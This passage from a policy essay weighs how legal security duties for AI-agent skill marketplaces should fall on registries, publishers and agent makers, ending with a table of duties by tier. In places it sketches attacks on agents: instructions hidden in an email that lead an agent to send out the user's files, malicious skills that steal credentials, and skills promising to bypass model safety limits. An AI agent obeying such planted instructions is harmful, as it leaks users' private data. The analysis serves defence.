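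A second login step makes sense for publishers of popular skills because anyone who takes over their accounts can reach many users at once. But popularity doesn't reliably predict whether a skill is malicious. In their sample of ClawHub skills, Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 4.6% of the least downloaded and 2.0% of the most downloaded. The other marketplace they studied showed no trend. On both marketplaces, popular skills were more likely to carry serious exposure, mainly because they do more.

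Attackers can also stay below any per-listing threshold by publishing dozens of similar skills. A law could apply the threshold to a publisher's combined listings, but this only helps if the marketplace can tell when several accounts belong to one person.

### Control over the code

Control means the power to change software or stop its distribution. The Cyber Resilience Act uses control to distinguish maintainers from contributors. The UK government's *Code of practice for app store operators and app developers (updated)* (2023) similarly describes a store's operator as whoever can add and remove apps.

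The degree of control someone has is useful for identifying who can fix a problem, but not for deciding how much that person should do, because a hobbyist has complete control over a text file that three people use.

A skill's publisher may also lose control of it once someone installs it. Pandey and colleagues write, "Installation is a copy," because the user places a folder where the agent will look for it. The publisher can correct the listing but can't change copies already installed. The agent's maker can still design the agent to refuse a dangerous copy.

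Some publishers keep control of a skill by having it fetch its instructions from their own server. The skill that recommended financial products for commission worked this way. A law that bases duties on control should therefore cover whatever a skill fetches after installation.

### Access to the user's machine

Access is what a skill can make an agent do with the user's files, accounts and command line. It is the measure most closely related to the harm one installation can cause. The UK code uses this measure for apps. It says developers should not request permissions an app doesn't need, and stores must show users each permission and the reason for it before they download the app.

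Most skills have some powerful access, so a useful rule needs a higher threshold. Pandey and colleagues looked for a more dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send data out. If a skill has all three, an attacker could hide an instruction in an email that makes the agent send back the user's files. Only 628 of the 6,309 listings, or 10%, had this combination.

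Even these skills are mostly legitimate, so a law should not ban them. It could instead require an agent to ask the user before sending anything out. The RADAAR plugin in case B might need the user's approval before posting in a customer's name, while the text-only guide in case A would not.

If duties rose with the access a skill declares, publishers would have a reason to understate it, and many already do. Nothing enforces these declarations. Phone operating systems, by contrast, block apps from using anything they haven't requested, so developers tend to request too much. If agents blocked undeclared access, a skill that declared too little wouldn't work. Access is therefore a workable basis for legal duties only if agent makers build the controls to enforce declarations.

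A sensible law would combine several measures. It could use control to identify who is able to act, and access to identify the skills that need more care. It could use reach to estimate how many people a failure could harm, and revenue and staff to judge how much work a party can take on.

### The case for marketplaces

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Applied to skills, this idea supports putting most duties on marketplaces. The argument has three premises:

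1. Duties belong with whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply.
2. A marketplace can verify publishers, scan skills, withdraw them and warn users.
3. Maintainers and users mostly cannot do these things.

Reviewing skills at the marketplace can save a lot of time. If 10,000 people each spend ten minutes reading a skill before they install it, they spend 1,667 hours in total, and most still won't recognise an attack. One trained reviewer at the marketplace could read it in ten minutes.

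Applying the first premise could be unfair, because the party that can act at the lowest cost may be a charity that earns nothing from the activity. It could also make others careless, since a publisher who expects the marketplace to find every flaw has less reason to test a skill.

Both problems shrink if duties depend on who can most easily prevent each kind of harm. A marketplace is best placed to stop malicious publishers, since it can remove all of their listings at once. A careless publisher knows the code and can usually fix a flaw more easily than anyone else. For over-privileged skills, the agent's maker can build one set of limits that applies to every skill. The cheapest-avoider argument therefore supports strong duties for marketplaces to act against malware, but not a general duty to answer for everything they list.

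### What a marketplace can do

Verifying publishers takes less work than checking every skill. The 6,309 listings in the study by Pandey and colleagues came from 2,392 publishers, one of which had 266. Verification also makes it harder for a banned attacker to return under a new name.

Identity checks would drive away some honest volunteers who publish under pseudonyms, and a determined attacker can use a stolen identity. A marketplace could limit these problems by checking only people who charge for skills or whose skills have the dangerous combination of access. OpenAI already verifies everyone who submits a plugin, but it has far more money than a free registry.

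Scanning is the least reliable of the four tasks. Most flags are wrong when malicious skills are rare, and the same scanner may give a different verdict on a repeat scan. When Pandey and colleagues repeated 89 scans, 84% of the verdicts stayed the same. Most of the changes affected borderline skills, but under a rule that banned every flagged skill, whether a skill stayed listed could depend on the day it was scanned. The researchers also saw no visible effect of either marketplace's screening policy on its rate of threats, though they sampled the two marketplaces differently and do not rank them.

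These errors are a reason to use scanners to choose what people review, rather than to make each flag legally binding. A marketplace can still act on a confirmed report from a user or researcher, whatever its scanner found.

Withdrawing a skill is easy, but it protects only people who haven't installed it. Tencent (2026) reports that the ClawHavoc campaign involved 1,184 malicious skills, more than Koi counted, and 247,000 installations. The installation figure may include inflated download counts, but even if the true number were a tenth of that, deleting the listings would have left nearly 25,000 installations in place.

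Warning those users is harder when a registry doesn't know who they are. The registry could instead publish a list of withdrawn skills for installers and agents to check, so an agent could alert its user without the registry tracking anyone.

### Skills from outside the marketplace

Users can bypass marketplaces. Huxiu's *AI能力市场交易的不是Skill文件，而是可被托付的工作* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the skills market, describes distribution through GitHub and similar sites as one of three main forms, and private libraries that companies build for their own staff as another. If marketplaces became much stricter, some publishers would tell users to copy a folder from GitHub instead.

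GitHub is itself a host and must act on notices of illegal content in the EU, but it can't review every folder that might serve as a skill. A better reply is to add a second check in the agent, which could compare a skill from any source with a shared list of known malicious ones before loading it. Someone could defeat a simple comparison by changing a few characters, so the list would mainly stop old copies of known malicious skills, such as the one JFrog exposed.

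### What maintainers and users can do

The third premise is true of most publishers of small free projects and most individual users, but much less true of a framework's maintainer. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of mandatory marketplace review among the structural causes of the worst threats. But it also lists two causes that a marketplace can't remove: the skill system has no firm boundary between data and instructions, and a user who approves a skill once goes on trusting it.

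A framework's maintainer could at least reduce these risks, for instance by asking for approval again when a skill changes or by running new skills in a sandbox. A legal duty to do this would suit a company that sells an agent, or a foundation with paid engineers, better than a volunteer.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) would keep maintainers' contributions voluntary. A post on its *Global Cyber Policy* page argues that projects can publish information about their security without guaranteeing anything, and that manufacturers must judge that information for themselves. This protects maintainers from being punished for openness, but it relies on manufacturers to do their own security work. In the survey Liu describes, 51% of respondents passively relied on the original projects for security fixes, up from 46% a year earlier.

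Businesses that use agents can protect themselves better than individuals can. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's IMDA, applies the country's governance framework for agents to OpenClaw. Such guidance can help an employer that controls what its staff install, but few individuals will follow a corporate deployment guide.

### What a non-profit can afford

Many software repositories are non-profits, and heavy duties could force them to close. When OpenSSF launched the package-repository principles, it said that security measures "must be balanced with resource constraints", according to a report reposted by Vulners. If a free registry shut down, its users might move to places with no screening.

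The right trigger depends on the duty. A reporting channel and a public list of withdrawn skills cost little to run, and automated scanning can be cheap too. Human review and independent audits cost much more. A law could require the cheap measures from every open registry and phase in the expensive ones as a registry's reach grows, giving operators with little money more time to comply.

For example, the law could require a registry with more than one million monthly users to warn users about withdrawn malware and answer credible reports quickly, even if it had only ten staff. The registry could remain exempt from audits until it became much larger. One million is an arbitrary figure, but an intermediate step would reduce the present jump in duties at 45 million. Companies whose paid agents load skills from a free registry could help pay for its screening, which they would otherwise get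 for free.

Donations already cover some of this work, but they give donors influence and can stop at any time. A compulsory contribution would be more dependable, though legislators would have to prevent the paying companies from choosing which skills stay listed.

### Too much power for a few stores

If only large companies can afford to comply, strict rules could leave a few stores controlling which skills people can use. App stores show how much power that gives an operator. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Apple's and Google's mobile platforms "strategic market status", which brings them under special competition rules, according to its *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026). Ashfords' *Apple and Google commit to app store reforms* explains the CMA's concern that their control over distribution could disadvantage developers and restrict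 competition.

In April 2026 the CMA accepted commitments from both companies to review apps transparently, protect developers' data and handle complaints clearly. Similar rules could accompany security duties for skill marketplaces, to stop an AI company from using safety as a pretext to reject a rival's skill. These rules would help a publisher whose skill is rejected, but they wouldn't give it another marketplace to use.

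The market for skills is still open enough for legislators to avoid this. Huxiu reported in July that no single commission-based store dominated it the way Apple's does on the iPhone. Large companies want that position, and TMTPost's *腾讯、阿里、字节，混战Skill商店* describes Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance as fighting over skill stores. Keeping basic duties cheap enough for small registries would help preserve them as alternatives.

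### The package-repository principles

The principles by Cable and Steindler are the closest existing standard for a free registry. Cable worked at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and Steindler at GitHub. They published version 0.1 in February 2024 with a working group at OpenSSF.

The principles set four levels of maturity, from 0 to 3, across four areas: how publishers log in, what each account may do, the repository's general security, and the command-line tools that install packages. Level 0 means very little security. Every repository should be working towards at least Level 1, which includes verified email addresses, support for multi-factor authentication, a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and steps against packages with deceptively similar names.

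At Level 2, the repository scans for malware, lets users report suspicious packages, and stops anyone from replacing a published version with different code. Level 3 adds multi-factor authentication for all maintainers, periodic security reviews, and support for build provenance, a record of how and where a package was built. At this level, the repository also publishes malicious-package warnings in a standard format that other software can read. Cable and Steindler call Level 3 "aspirational", especially for small repositories.

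ClawHub already does part of Level 2 by scanning for malware. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a non-profit's list of security risks, finds that skill registries largely lack provenance controls.

The principles fit skills imperfectly because they were written for code packages. They don't cover harmful instructions in plain English or the access a skill gets. They also call for a verified email address, not a verified identity, so the anonymous seller in case C could comply easily.

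Several repositories announced improvements when CISA promoted the principles in 2024. SC Magazine's *CISA's open source software security initiatives detailed* mentions a threat model for Rust's package repository and wider use of publishing without stored passwords for Python. These announcements don't show that fewer malicious packages reached users.

### The UK code for app stores

The UK code is stricter on operators than the package-repository principles are, and it applies equally to stores of every size. An operator must check each app and update before approving it. Once it has verified that an app is clearly malicious, it must make the app unavailable within 48 hours and should review the developer's other apps. The developer then has seven days to appeal.

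Operators must also tell existing users within 30 days that an app is no longer available and link to instructions for removing it. This duty is not limited to purchases, unlike the similar one in the Digital Services Act.

Under a useful rule in the code, the store should accept and assess any vulnerability report that the developer doesn't acknowledge. If the store finds the report credible and the developer still doesn't respond, the store should make the app unavailable.

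The 48 hours start only once the operator has verified the malware, so an operator could leave a report unread for two months without missing the deadline. A stronger rule would also set a time limit for examining a credible report, perhaps a longer one for small registries or during a mass attack.

The code is voluntary, and there is little evidence of its effect. The government first published it in December 2022 and asked operators for progress reports in May 2023. Operators had made progress but reported barriers, so the government clarified several provisions and extended the implementation period to June 2024, after which it planned to review adherence. The UK government's *App security and privacy* (2022) collection, last updated in December 2024, contains surveys of developers and consumers but no evaluation of whether stores follow the code.

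The UK government's *App security and privacy interventions* (2022) records 59 responses to its consultation and broad support for exploring how to make the code binding through regulation.

### China's rules for agents

China has been quicker than most countries to write rules specifically for agents. In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy that classifies agents by use and potential harm. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, agents in sensitive sectors may face registration with the authorities, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the policy relies on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

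The policy also calls for more secure use of "extension tools", which would naturally include skills, and for distribution platforms to set fair rules on each side's responsibilities. It does not set a deadline for removing a malicious skill or a threshold based on the number of users.

Classifying agents by purpose works poorly for agents that can do many kinds of tasks. An OpenClaw agent that manages an inbox is doing office work, so it would probably fall into the group with lighter duties. But a malicious skill could use the same agent to steal passwords or empty a wallet. What the agent can access would be a better guide to that risk than its purpose.

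In July, a Chinese standards committee followed with more detailed security guidelines for individuals and organisations that use agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. At the end of that month, the committee published a draft on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) also reports an approved project for a mandatory national standard.

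Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that China's national internet emergency centre, CNCERT, warned about skills that promise to bypass a model's safety limits or earn money by mining cryptocurrency. CNCERT urged users and operators to be vigilant, but this advice does not create a duty to screen skills.

In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary pledge on agents, according to People's Daily Online's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) notes that a new national plan calls for better assessment and registration of agents, so government checks may become more formal. These measures are too recent for anyone to have shown that they reduce harm.

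### Duties from volunteer to very large marketplace

The table combines existing law, voluntary standards and proposals. Each tier of marketplace also has the duties of the tiers below it. The laws are European unless the table names a state. The voluntary standards were written for packages and apps, so applying them to skills would extend their scope.

| Tier | Duty | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
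| Volunteer | No security duties for free software they don't monetise | Cyber Resilience Act | Law |
| Volunteer | Liability only for gross negligence or a clear departure from professional practice | Choi | Proposal |
| Foundation that supports a framework | Security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting | Cyber Resilience Act | Law, probably from December 2027 |
| Company or paid seller whose skill contains code | Secure design and support, normally for at least five years | Cyber Resilience Act | Law, from December 2027 |
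| Company or paid seller whose skill contains code | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Cyber Resilience Act | Law, since September 2026 |
| Company that sells an agent | Enforce limits on skills' access and ask before risky actions | No specific rule yet | Proposal |
| Any open registry | Accept notices of illegal content and explain removals | Digital Services Act | Law |
| Any open registry | Verify email addresses and support multi-factor authentication | Cable and Steindler, Level 1 | Voluntary |
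| Any open registry | Remove verified malware within 48 hours and tell existing users | UK government | Voluntary |
| Any open registry | Publish a list of withdrawn skills that agents can check | No specific rule yet | Proposal |
| Registry with over one million monthly users | Examine credible malware reports by a fixed deadline, whatever its staff numbers | No specific rule yet | Proposal |
| Large company's marketplace | Handle complaints and join out-of-court dispute settlement | Digital Services Act | Law |
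| Large company's marketplace | Check traders' identities if consumers can buy from them | Digital Services Act | Law |
| Large company's marketplace | Help pay for screening at free registries that its paid agent uses | No specific rule yet | Proposal |
| Large company that also develops frontier models, with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | New York's RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 |
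| Very large marketplace, with 45 million monthly EU users | Assess systemic risks, pay for an annual audit and give researchers data | Digital Services Act | Law, once designated |
| Very large marketplace, with 45 million monthly EU users | Require multi-factor authentication for all publishers and support build provenance | Based on Cable and Steindler, Level 3 | Proposal to make a voluntary standard binding |
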